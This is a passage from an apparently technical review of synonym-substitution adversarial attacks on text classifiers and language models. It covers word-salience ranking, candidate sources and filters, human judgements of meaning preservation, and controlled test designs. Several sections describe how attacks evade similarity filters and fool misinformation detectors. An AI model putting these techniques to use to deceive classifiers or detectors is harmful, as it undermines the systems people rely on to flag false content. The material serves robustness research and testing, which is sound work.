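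A few swaps of this kind can outweigh the words that indicate the label. Suppose a negative review of 100 words has five informative words, each contributing 0.8 to the score for "negative", or 4.0 in total. An attacker who leaves those five alone can flip the label with 11 swaps worth 0.4 each. If each of the other 95 words has three synonyms, and all these words have an expected count of 50 per class, then about 21 of the 95 should have a synonym worth at least 0.4 more than the original. This estimate treats the synonyms as independent. The paper uses the same reasoning to derive a general lower bound on the chance that an attack limited to uninformative words succeeds.

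This helps explain why random order can do well. Deleting "certainly" would not change the score, so a salience ranking puts it near the bottom, but replacing it can still do damage. A random search that tries every synonym at each position will find such a swap as soon as it reaches the word. PWWS can find it early because its ranking includes the effect of the synonyms. On film reviews with HowNet, PWWS had a success rate 20 points higher than unknown-word ranking, which beat random order by only about 5 points. We would expect this if the replacement often matters more than the original word's influence, though the pattern was much weaker with WordNet.

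The argument fits some models better than others. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up one weight per word, uses this log-ratio as the weight, so a spurious word is certain to shift its score. For neural networks, Kuleshov and colleagues have to assume that such words shift the score by at least some amount. A language model answering a question about a document didn't learn the task from a small set of labelled examples, so the calculation doesn't directly apply. A tester should still be wary of assuming that only salient words can change the output.

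### Rankings from LIME and substitutes from attention layers

Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, ranked words with LIME, a general method for explaining a classifier's output. LIME runs the classifier on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. Each word's score is its weight in that model. Chiramal and Soh then replaced the highest-scoring words with synonyms from WordNet.

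The paper's main example is a short negative text about a firm at risk of bankruptcy. Replacing the word "Poor" in "Poor stability" gave 12 versions, 11 of which made a BERT classifier switch to "positive". Four did so with a second model, one with a third and none with a fourth. One version changed only the capital letter, and the one that switched the most models to "positive" read "short stability", which is hardly a fair rewording. The paper doesn't compare choosing words with LIME to choosing them at random, or give a success rate over a whole dataset. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, but so does deletion.

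Dhole (2025), in *Adversarial Lens*, used a model's attention layers to supply the replacement token, not to choose which position to edit. A trained converter identifies the token each intermediate layer of Llama-3.1-8B would predict at a given position, and that token replaces the original. The model's accuracy at picking the better of two arguments fell from 0.42 to 0.34, but with 75 test examples this is a difference of only six, so much of the drop could be chance. Dhole fixed the position and layer in advance and didn't compare the result with random replacements. In a wider trial of 36 combinations of layer and position, accuracy ranged from 0.366 to 0.479, so some substitutions raised it.

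Neither study tests whether choosing words by salience works better than choosing them at random on a current language model. The four studies in the table above that make this comparison used BERT or LSTM classifiers, so their results are only a rough guide to how a recent model would respond to edits in a supplied document.

### How often wording matters, and whether it ever does

A tester who picks both the position and the synonym at random can estimate how often that kind of rewording changes the answer. If 4 out of 200 such edits change it, the estimate is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 5 per cent. A targeted search instead tries to find any permitted edit that changes the answer, however unusual.

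Random and targeted edits can affect the same model very differently. In experiments by Kuleshov and colleagues, an LSTM classified 94.7 per cent of Yelp reviews correctly. Its accuracy was 94.5 per cent after random edits and 33.2 per cent after a search for damaging ones, which typically replaced about a tenth of the words. Most reviews therefore had some rewording that the model misclassified, but random edits rarely found it.

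Random edits can miss rare failures. If one permitted substitution in 1,000 changes the answer, 200 random edits will miss it about 82 per cent of the time. But a ranked search can miss failures too. On Yelp reviews with WordNet, Yoo and colleagues also tried particle swarm optimisation, which improves a population of altered texts over many rounds. It succeeded on 74.9 per cent of reviews, compared with 55.3 per cent for unknown-word ranking with the same substitutes. For about a fifth of the reviews, a damaging edit existed and the ranked search didn't find it. Particle swarm optimisation took an average of 28,971 queries per successful attack, compared with 232 for the ranked search.

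Whether the edits are targeted or random affects the score that Jung proposed, which averages the divergence over altered copies of the context. Averaging over random edits estimates the effect of a typical rewording. Replacing the most influential words with the most damaging synonyms moves the average towards the worst case, so the same model would usually look less grounded on the same document. Targeted edits are better for discovering that an answer depends on the word "shut", while random edits indicate how often that would matter if someone else had written the notice. A tester who wants both figures has to draw the random edits separately, because a targeted search mostly tries replacements for the highest-ranked words.

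## What counts as a synonym, and how often substitutes change the meaning

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that most of the replacements that the developers of these attacks call synonyms had the wrong sense or were not synonyms at all. How much this matters depends on how one defines a synonym and on the question the model has to answer.

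### Four grades of sameness

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) defines paraphrases as units of language that carry the same meaning but may differ in words and structure. "The same meaning" can be interpreted loosely or strictly. The table lists four interpretations, from loosest to strictest. For each, it gives an edit to the museum notice that meets that requirement but no stricter one.

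| What stays the same | Requirement | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The words pick out the same thing | "The museum" to "the oldest building in town" |
| Truth conditions | The sentence is true in exactly the same situations | "16" to "four squared" |
| Sense in this sentence | A reader who knows both words sees at once that the sentences mean the same | "pupils" to "schoolkids" |
| Tone | The formality and attitude match too | "shut" to "closed" |

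If the museum happens to be the oldest building in town, the first edit still refers to the same place, but a visitor who doesn't know this can no longer use the notice to answer the Tuesday question. "Four squared" is always 16, though the reader has to calculate it. A matched-sense synonym meets the third requirement.

Some expressions have few substitutes that preserve their meaning. "Important" is an everyday synonym for "significant", but a statistician who calls a difference "significant" is making a different claim. Longer terms can become unrecognisable if one word changes, as when the psychologist Abraham Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" becomes a "ranking of needs". Compounds such as "hotdog" and "deadline" don't mean what their parts suggest, so replacing one part loses the meaning of the whole word.

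Names don't have synonyms, but the same thing can have more than one name. "Samuel Clemens" and "Mark Twain" refer to the same man, so either name works in "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*". In a report of belief, however, swapping the names can make a true sentence false. For example, Anna may believe that Mark Twain wrote the book but never have heard of Samuel Clemens. A quotation must keep the speaker's exact words, so if the museum's director said "We are shut on Tuesdays", a text that quotes the director as saying "closed" is wrong, even though "closed" meets all four requirements.

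In computer code, by contrast, a substitute name doesn't need a similar meaning if the question is what the program outputs. A programmer can rename the variable "closed_days" to "x7" without affecting what the program does, as long as every occurrence changes. Changing it to "shut_days" in only one place will probably break the program. But if the question is what the variable is for, "x7" would remove the evidence that the original name provided.

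### How much sameness the question requires

The synonym test requires, at minimum, that a careful reader would give the same answer from the altered context as from the original. "Irises" meets this requirement for the Tuesday question but not for the question about free admission. "Schoolkids" meets it for both, but not for a question about whether the notice sounds formal.

A tester who accepts every edit that meets this minimum will learn less from a changed answer. If the model changes its answer about Tuesdays to "yes" after "pupils" becomes "irises", it has made a mistake, because the correct answer is still "no". But the edit also changed the meaning of the notice, so the mistake doesn't show that the model depends on wording alone. The tester would need a matched-sense synonym to show that.

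A substitute can easily leave the correct answer unchanged when the question is coarse. Most studies use film or restaurant reviews and ask only whether the review is positive or negative. Replacing "film" with "play" in a glowing review changes what the review is about but not the correct label. Questions about a retrieved document usually ask for a particular fact, so a small change to the document can alter the correct answer.

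### Where programs find substitutes

WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense. TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors, which are word embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart. Other attacks use a masked language model such as BERT, which is trained to fill gaps in text. These attacks can hide the word and take the model's predictions (infilling), or leave the word visible and take the alternatives the model ranks highest at that position (reconstruction).

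A word that fits a gap well may mean the opposite of the word it replaces. In "The museum is ___ on Tuesdays", "open" fits at least as well as "closed". Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, point out that a word can fit the context without preserving the meaning. But *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, replaces random words with a masked model's top alternatives and labels the method "meaning-preserving".

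Most attacks then filter the candidates. A part-of-speech filter makes an adjective replace an adjective, for instance, although TextFooler's version lets nouns and verbs replace each other. A grammar checker rejects texts with new errors. Similarity filters compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

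which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A word filter compares the old word with the new one. A sentence filter compares embeddings of the original and altered text, often using only the seven words on each side of the replacement.

The table shows the settings of five attacks. BERT-Attack and BAE date from 2020, and TFAdjusted is Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler.

| Attack | Source of candidates | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Other filters |
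|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | WordNet | None | None | None |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 0.5 | 0.878 | Part of speech |
| BERT-Attack | Reconstruction | None | 0.2 to 0.7, depending on the texts | Limit on words replaced |
| BAE | Infilling | None | 0.936 | None listed |
| TFAdjusted | Counter-fitted vectors | 0.9 | 0.98 | Part of speech, grammar checker |

### How many substitutes have the right sense

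Chiang and Lee illustrate the problem with WordNet using a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and WordNet lists one synonym for that sense, "commend". For another sense, to push for something, it lists "urge" and "advocate". PWWS combines all three words into one list and tries each of them.

To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news items that PWWS had altered to make BERT misclassify their topic. A program assigned a WordNet sense to each original word, and they checked whether the replacement belonged to that sense. Of 26,600 replacements, 20.2 per cent were matched-sense synonyms and 75.4 per cent were synonyms in some other sense. Another 3.8 per cent were different forms of the same word, such as another tense. In one item, "around the world" became "around the cosmos", and a scientist's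 analysis of a politician's blood became an analysis of his "lineage".

A program assigned the senses, so some of these labels must be wrong, but the errors would have to be very common to reverse the conclusion. If the program chose the wrong sense for 30 per cent of the words, equally often for good and bad replacements, the true share of matched-sense synonyms could be no higher than about 29 per cent. A more serious limitation is that WordNet draws fine distinctions, so a mismatched sense doesn't always change the answer. For example, "I highly advocate it" is awkward, but a reader would still take it as praise.

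For the other sources, Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had replaced in news items and collected 30 candidate substitutes for each word. The table gives the average number of each type.

| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted vectors | Infilling | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-sense synonym | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
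| Another form of the word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Other | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

These numbers make the sources look worse than they are, because many words have far fewer than 30 synonyms. For "recommend" in the review, even a perfect source could supply only "commend", and would score 1 out of 30. A tester who asks for 30 candidates will therefore mostly get words that are not synonyms, whatever the source.

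"Other" may include acceptable replacements that WordNet doesn't list. Chiang and Lee did not have people check these words, though the examples they print are mostly unrelated to the original words. People don't fully agree on which substitutes are good. *Learning to Substitute Words with Model-based Score Ranking* (2025) describes human lists of substitutes as subjective and incomplete, and concludes that a suggestion missing from such a list is not necessarily an error. In a survey for *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025), users preferred words that a program had chosen to suit the whole sentence, even over substitutes from the reference list.

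Researchers still use WordNet without checking which sense of a word is meant. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) replaces random nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with WordNet synonyms, on the grounds that this largely preserves the meaning. Restricting the part of speech would not prevent this problem with "recommend", which is a verb in both senses.

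### Whether similarity filters catch the bad ones

Chiang and Lee then tested whether word similarity could separate matched-sense synonyms from other replacements. They measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and, according to them, 0.5 for guessing.

| Replacement to filter out | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.980 |
| Random rare word | 0.919 |
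| Random common word | 0.900 |
| Synonym in another sense | 0.627 |
| Another form of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter is good at rejecting antonyms, as expected, since its vectors keep antonyms apart. It is poor at rejecting synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, probably because each word has one vector for all its senses. "Pupils", for example, has the same vector in a notice about schools as in a text about eyes.

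A sentence filter takes the surrounding words into account, but it did no better. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in each news item, using one type of replacement at a time. Even when the replacements were random common words, the similarity to the original usually stayed above 0.80, while attacks often set the threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and synonyms in the wrong sense about as high as those in the right one. Chiang and Lee's explanation is that most sentence encoders are not trained to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words. A sentence filter would therefore probably accept "open" in the museum notice.

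*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) found a related weakness in a system that compares the reasons given for a verdict. The system scored 0.770 at detecting replaced reasoning but only 0.617 at detecting changes of scope, which the paper counts as a failure. A change of scope can be as small as turning "shut on Tuesdays" into "shut on some Tuesdays". According to the paper, neither embeddings nor sets of tokens capture differences in quantity, time range or possibility. The answers to questions about a contract or a medical guideline often depend on those differences.

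Comparing each altered text with the previous version instead of the original can weaken a filter further, because a series of small permitted changes can add up to a large one. The version of TextFooler that Hauser and colleagues used made comparisons this way. When they compared every altered text with the original instead, the attack success rate fell from 85.0 to 25.0 per cent on news items and from 90.5 to 49.2 per cent on Yelp reviews.

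### What readers thought of the altered texts

Human ratings avoid relying on WordNet, but they depend on how researchers word the question. Morris and colleagues note that earlier studies often asked how "similar" two texts were, and people tend to call texts similar if they share most of their words. Morris and colleagues instead asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For each attack method and dataset, they collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful attacks.

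TextFooler's average rating was 3.28, and that of an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues was 2.70. Both were below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The raters often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

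Hauser and colleagues asked about one replacement at a time, since readers of a long text may overlook a changed word. For each of four attacks, they showed raters 100 replacements with some surrounding text and highlighted the changed word. Five people rated each replacement from 1 to 7. Ten people also rated pairs of words with no context. PWWS and TextFooler scored about the same on words alone (3.83 and 3.88), but in context PWWS fell to 2.70 and TextFooler to 3.47. One would expect PWWS to fall further if many WordNet synonyms had the wrong sense for the sentence.

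In a first trial of the word pairs, many raters accepted "good" and "bad" as interchangeable, apparently because both fit the same sentences. Hauser and colleagues then added a note with an example, explaining that the question was about meaning. People can make the same mistake as a masked language model if the instructions are unclear.

They then estimated how many complete attacks preserved the meaning. If $p$ is the share of replacements with an average rating of at least 5 ("somewhat agree"), and $p(i)$ is the share of attacks that make $i$ replacements, then

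$$P(\text{valid attack}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, p^{\,i}.$$

For TextFooler, $p$ was 0.24. An attack with one replacement would then be valid 24 per cent of the time, one with two about 6 per cent, and one with three about 1 per cent. Over all attacks, the estimated share that were valid was about 4 per cent for TextFooler and 1 per cent for BAE, with the other two methods in between. The paper therefore claims that 96 to 99 per cent of the attacks don't preserve meaning.

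The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think it therefore overestimates the share of valid attacks, because a reader is less likely to accept several changes together than each one separately. But good replacements may cluster in texts that are easy to reword, which would raise the true share. At the extreme, if 24 per cent of texts contained only good replacements and the rest only bad ones, 24 per cent of TextFooler's attacks would be valid. The ratings of single replacements are therefore stronger evidence than the estimate for whole attacks.

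Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, gave a larger group (378 people) the easier task of labelling reviews as positive or negative. Participants correctly labelled 88.78 per cent of the original reviews and 71.86 per cent of those altered by nine attacks. The paper presents the other 28.14 per cent of altered reviews as having changed class for human readers. Since participants also mislabelled about 11 per cent of the originals, the edits account for only about 17 percentage points.

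Four attacks appear in both this study and the one by Hauser and colleagues.

| Attack | Replacements rated as preserving the meaning | Altered reviews labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% |

The attacks rank in the same order in both columns, though the levels are very different. Readers rejected about three quarters of TextFooler's replacements, yet they labelled its reviews almost as accurately as the originals. Most of the bad synonyms evidently didn't change such a coarse label. BAE altered its reviews so badly that readers' labels were only slightly more accurate than guesses.

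Fact-checking is closer to answering questions about a document. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which six teams altered texts to fool misinformation detectors. Two people compared a sample of the altered fact-checking texts with the originals, and a third settled disagreements. Changing a name, year or place counted as changing the meaning. The published *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* lists 318 texts that preserved the meaning, 246 that changed it and 116 that made no sense. So 47 per cent of the 680 texts preserved the meaning, although the overview describes only 600 pairs.

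This average includes teams that replaced letters with lookalike characters, which a reader barely notices. Two teams that replaced words did much worse. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that 7 per cent of its altered texts preserved the original meaning, and suggests that this was largely because it used a masked language model to generate replacements. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports 11 per cent. When the OpenFact team examined some of its own examples, it found that about half introduced false information, for example by changing "a professional athlete" to "a professional maid".

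All these raters saw only successful attacks, which probably contain more bad replacements than an ordinary set of edits. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people also tried to change a classifier's label by replacing words. Their edits preserved the sentiment of a text less well than machine-made ones and read about as naturally.

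The attacks' designers had used few human evaluators. Dyrmishi and colleagues counted two for TextFooler, three for BAE and six for PWWS.

### Stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose better thresholds, 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They added LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, and called the result TFAdjusted. Its average ratings for meaning were 4.06, 3.94 and 4.18 on three sets of reviews, up from 3.41, 3.05 and 3.37. But its success rate at fooling BERT fell from 93.2 to 5.3 per cent on Yelp reviews, and from about 86 per cent to between 10 and 14 per cent on the other two sets.

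The word threshold caused most of the fall in the success rate. Removing it raised the rate on Yelp reviews from 5.3 to 74.6 per cent, while removing the sentence threshold raised it only to 22.9 per cent and removing the grammar checker to 5.8 per cent.

Many of the edits that still worked did not use synonyms. In one, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" made BERT label a negative review positive. Chiang and Lee tested word similarity and found that different forms of one word tend to have more similar vectors than true synonyms do, so a high similarity threshold keeps "films" and discards "movie". They also found that TFAdjusted had changed "recall vote" to "recall voted" and "oil market" to "oil marketed".

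The grammar checker often missed such errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool had found no mistakes, and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per item. A tester who relies on these filters may unknowingly measure how a model reacts to bad grammar instead of synonyms.

### Large models as writers of synonyms

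A large language model can use the sentence when suggesting a word, so it should match senses better. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGLM-Pro for 15 synonyms of a word as used in a given sentence. Their attack, LLM-Attack, ranked words by influence, as earlier attacks do, but did not replace names or pronouns. It also applied similarity filters.

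Two evaluators correctly labelled 89.1 per cent of the reviews altered by LLM-Attack and 90.2 per cent of the originals. When TextFooler and BAE used the same filters, the evaluators correctly labelled 78.3 per cent of TextFooler's reviews and 77.2 per cent of BAE's. They suspected a computer had altered 13.0 per cent of LLM-Attack's reviews and 56.5 per cent of TextFooler's. LLM-Attack succeeded less often, on 25.5 to 53.7 per cent of reviews depending on the dataset, while TextFooler with the same filters succeeded on 31.4 to 76.0 per cent. TextFooler may therefore have succeeded more often partly because its synonyms were worse. But the evaluators were labelling sentiment, and as the earlier table shows, a review can keep its label while many of its words change meaning.

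Researchers have checked newer models' rewrites with varying strictness. For *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), three annotators examined 300 texts rewritten by advanced models and judged at least 92 per cent fluent and "topically faithful". Those criteria would not be enough for the synonym test. For example, "The museum shuts early on Tuesdays" is fluent and on the same topic as the original notice, but it changes the answer.

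*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a more suitable check. It reworded the instructions given to models that grade text and asked people whether the new instructions still set the same task. The raters largely agreed with one another. The paper also cites an average sentence similarity of 0.93, well above a common threshold of 0.80, as evidence that the rewording kept the meaning. The human check is better evidence, because a score above 0.80 means little given Chiang and Lee's results with random words, although the two studies used different encoders.

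### Large models as judges of synonyms

If a model can also check the replacements, a tester can screen thousands of them. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) cites a 2024 study that found 98 per cent agreement between people and measures based on a language model. In the 2025 paper's trials, a small judge (Qwen3 4B) differed from a much larger one by only 1.4 per cent in accuracy and was usually stricter.

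Those judges compared answers to questions, where the standard can be loose. The paper treats "the early Polish state" and "Poland" as identical in meaning, which is reasonable if the question asks which country a medieval king ruled. But in a document about Poland's borders over the centuries, replacing one with the other could make a true sentence false. A judge for the synonym test should therefore see the question as well as both versions of the context.

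Smaller models can also be too lenient. *YESciEval* (2025) deliberately damaged the grammar of scientific summaries to test whether model judges would mark them down. Llama 8B gave far too favourable scores and sometimes invented its own criteria. The task was to grade quality rather than compare meanings, but a judge that overlooks obvious damage may well miss a subtle change in meaning.

A judge may also approve a text because hardly anything in it has changed. *perturber* (2026), a service that rewords text, used Llama-3.3-70B to judge 313 pairs and also measured how many characters differed, so that near-identical texts would not inflate the results. Counting changed characters can't prevent this problem in synonym substitution, which changes only a word or two by design. A tester could instead mix in known bad edits, such as replacing "shut" with "open", and check that the judge rejects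 them.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) compared two judges on the same paraphrases. GPT-5-mini rejected only 1.1 to 2.1 per cent of those that GPT-4o-mini had accepted. If GPT-5-mini's verdicts are correct, GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejected between 8.4 and 52.3 per cent of good paraphrases, by the paper's measure. Wrong rejections are less harmful to the synonym test than wrong acceptances, because rejecting a good synonym loses the tester one altered copy, while accepting a bad one can create what looks like a fault in the model under test. But both judges came from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement does not establish that the accepted paraphrases were sound.

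## Why a search for changed answers collects bad synonyms, and the controls for it

Even when most of the synonyms in a test are good, most of the changed answers can come from the bad ones. Suppose a tester makes 100 swaps, 20 of which break the meaning, and the answer changes after 60 per cent of the bad swaps and 5 per cent of the good ones. Then 12 of the 16 changed answers come from bad swaps. If 80 of the 100 swaps are bad, the figure is 48 out of 49. (All these numbers are invented.)

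Looking only at changed answers multiplies the odds that a swap is bad by the ratio of the two rates:

$$\frac{\text{bad}}{\text{good}} \text{ among changed answers} = \frac{\text{bad}}{\text{good}} \text{ among all swaps} \times \frac{0.60}{0.05}.$$

Here the ratio is 12, so odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 1, and odds of 4 to 1 become 48 to 1. Many of the changed answers after bad swaps are correct for the new text, as when "open" replaces "shut".

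An attack keeps only the swaps that change the model's output, so it tends to collect bad synonyms. Hauser and colleagues found that the attacks they studied tended to choose replacements with low similarity to the original word. When they raised TextFooler's minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.8 and made its sentence filter slightly stricter, its success rate fell by more than two thirds, to 7.5 per cent on news items and 11.1 per cent on Yelp reviews.

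However, a stricter filter also leaves fewer replacements to try, which would lower the success rate even if the rejected ones were no worse than the rest. To estimate the 60 and 5 per cent in the calculation, someone would have to rate both the swaps that changed the answer and those that didn't.

### Why salient words make it worse

A bad synonym is more likely to change the correct answer when it replaces a salient word, and salient words may also be harder to replace. In the museum notice, "Tuesdays" ranks second and has no synonym, so a program that must suggest something might suggest "Wednesdays".

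Names, dates and numbers often supply the answer to a factual question, so bad swaps may be both more common and more damaging at salient positions. Chiang and Lee didn't study how an attack's choice of which word to replace affects the quality of its substitutes.

According to *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), people trying to fool a sentiment classifier replaced emotionally loaded words more often than programs did. Those are the words in a review where a slightly wrong synonym is most likely to change the correct label.

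### Repeated tries

A search can also find a changed answer when every synonym is good. Suppose a harmless swap changes a sampled answer 5 per cent of the time, simply because the model picks its tokens at random. In 20 independent tries, the probability of at least one change is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

A tester who stops at the first changed answer would therefore report a failure in nearly two thirds of documents.

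Yoo and colleagues point out that a text of $W$ words with $T$ substitutes each has $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions. Ten replaceable words with three synonyms each give more than a million. A ranked search tries only a few of these, but a single pass through the ten words still makes 30 tries, enough for a 79 per cent chance of a change in this example. The same problem arises with other kinds of attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses how an attack's success rate rises when one success among several samples is enough to count.

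Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, treat each edit as a separate statistical test. If each test has a false alarm rate of $\alpha$, $m$ independent tests produce at least one false alarm with probability $1 - (1-\alpha)^m$. They suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\alpha$ by $m$. For 20 swaps, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, and the chance of any false alarm is about 4.9 per cent. The stricter threshold makes real effects harder to detect, and by their approximation a tester would need about 1.9 times as many answers per swap to keep an 80 per cent chance of detecting the same effect.

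Many studies instead set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to zero. This removes most of the variation between runs, but the search can still mislead. If 5 per cent of good synonyms change an answer that was nearly tied with another, trying 20 synonyms gives a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. Such a change is a real effect of the wording, but the search makes it look more typical than it is.

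### Judging the substitutes before running the model

The tester can ask judges to screen every swap for bad synonyms before running the model on any of them. The judges see the question and both versions of the context, then decide whether the new word is a matched-sense synonym and whether a careful reader would still give the same answer. A judge who knew that the model's answer had changed might look harder for a fault in the synonym. Screening in advance also settles which swaps count, so the tester can't later drop those with inconvenient results.

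The table shows the expected number of changed answers for the two earlier examples if the judges reject 90 per cent of the bad swaps and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the good ones.

| Bad swaps out of 100 | Screening | Changed after bad swaps | Changed after good swaps | Share from bad swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | No | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| 20 | Yes | 1.2 | 3.6 | 25% |
| 80 | No | 48 | 1 | 98% |
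| 80 | Yes | 4.8 | 0.9 | 84% |

Fairly accurate judges are therefore not enough if the source of synonyms is poor. The tester also needs better candidates.

The human judges also need checking. Hauser and colleagues included word pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch" or "help" and "hindrance", and rejected workers who gave strange replies or finished a set of five text pairs in under a minute.

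Another check is to have one group of people answer the question from the original context and another group answer it from the altered one. The first group's error rate is the baseline. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that four of the nine attacks they studied made no significant difference to readers' accuracy. This check can miss a change of meaning that doesn't affect the question, so it can't replace the judgement about the word's sense.

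### Choosing words on one set of answers and measuring on another

A salience ranking can also pick up noise. Suppose a tester can't get the model's probabilities, so they delete each of the 13 words in the museum notice in turn and sample ten answers each time. If the true probability of "no" stays at 0.9 whichever word is deleted, each deletion still has a 7 per cent chance of producing seven or fewer "no" answers. The chance that at least one word appears to lower the probability by 0.2 or more is about 61 per cent.

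That word would then top the ranking. If the tester used the same ten answers to report its effect, the reported effect would be due only to chance. The tester should therefore use one set of answers to choose the word and the synonym, then draw new answers for every comparison. New answers are also needed when someone tries six approved synonyms for "shut" and keeps the most damaging, because the result that led them to choose it probably exaggerates its effect.

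When the tester can read the probabilities, repeating the same prompt adds little information. They can instead use one set of questions to choose a rule, such as replacing the highest-ranked word with its first approved synonym, and then measure the rule's effect on other questions.

A study of the search itself should give the control the same number of tries. If the search makes 20 swaps and keeps the worst result, the control should run the unchanged text 20 times and also keep the worst result. In the earlier example, both would find a changed answer 64 per cent of the time, so the search would provide no evidence that the wording affected the answer.

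### Six arms on the museum notice

Six versions of the test can separate these effects from a real dependence on wording. Each version is called an arm, the term for a group given a particular treatment in a medical trial. The table shows invented results for the question of whether you can visit on a Tuesday, with 100 new answers in each arm.

| Arm | Notice in the prompt | "No" out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
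| Unchanged repeats | The original | 90 |
| Low-salience synonym | "pupils" becomes "schoolkids" | 89 |
| Random position | One of three replaceable words, drawn anew each time | 83 |
| High-salience synonym | "shut" becomes "closed" | 72 |
| Meaning-changing edit | "shut" becomes "open" | 6 |
| No context | None | 30 |

The three replaceable words in the random arm are "shut", "pupils" and "admission", which becomes "entry". Each comparison between arms answers a different question.

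| Question | Arms to compare | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Does any small edit disturb the answer? | Low-salience and unchanged | 1 |
| How much does a typical one-word edit matter? | Random and unchanged | 7 |
| Does the wording of the influential word matter more than wording elsewhere? | High-salience and low-salience | 17 |
| Does ranking find more than chance? | High-salience and random | 11 |
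| Does the answer follow the meaning? | Meaning-changing and high-salience | 66 |
| Does having the notice matter? | No context and unchanged | 60 |

This model uses the notice, and its answers mostly follow the notice's meaning, but they also depend somewhat on the word "shut". It answers "no" much less often when the notice contains "open" than when there is no notice, so it must be using information from the altered notice, not just losing the information in the original. A model that relied on memory would answer "no" about 90 times in every arm.

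A hundred answers per arm are enough for some of these comparisons but not all. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 6 to 28 points for the 17-point difference, but it extends from just below zero to about 22 points for the 11-point difference between high-salience and random edits. These results all come from one notice, so a claim about the model would require tests on many documents.

Comparing swaps of high-salience and low-salience words doesn't correct for bad synonyms, because a bad synonym may change the answer more often when it replaces a high-salience word. Suppose 20 per cent of the swaps in each group are bad, and a bad swap changes the answer 60 per cent of the time for high-salience words but only 5 per cent of the time for low-salience words. Bad synonyms alone would then create a difference of 11 percentage points between the groups. The synonyms therefore have to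 be judged before the groups are compared.

The synonym arms should also change a similar share of tokens. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens changed by harmless paraphrasing from 5 to 60 per cent, the share of changed answers rose from 6 to 14 per cent on one medical question and from 5 to 13 per cent on another. The rarity of the synonyms may matter too. In the news items that Hauser and colleagues studied, the words TextFooler replaced occurred a median of 736 times in the training data, while the replacements occurred a median of 18 times. If the approved synonym for a salient word is rare, the low-salience arm should use an equally rare one.

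Comparing each edit with unchanged repeats may not be enough. Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of edit on three yes-or-no questions and two Llama models, drawing ten answers per prompt. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit changed the answers more than repetition did, but in only 2 of those 14 was its effect also significantly larger than a paraphrase's. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the paraphrases may not account for the whole drop from 14 to 2. The result is still a good reason to include the low-salience arm.

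### McNemar's test for paired answers

With many questions, the tester can compare two arms question by question, using McNemar's test (1947) if each result has two possible values, such as right and wrong. For example, a model might answer 200 questions, each with its own document, once after a low-salience swap and once after a high-salience swap.

| | Right after high-salience swap | Wrong after high-salience swap |
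|---|---|---|
| Right after low-salience swap | 150 | 22 |
| Wrong after low-salience swap | 8 | 20 |

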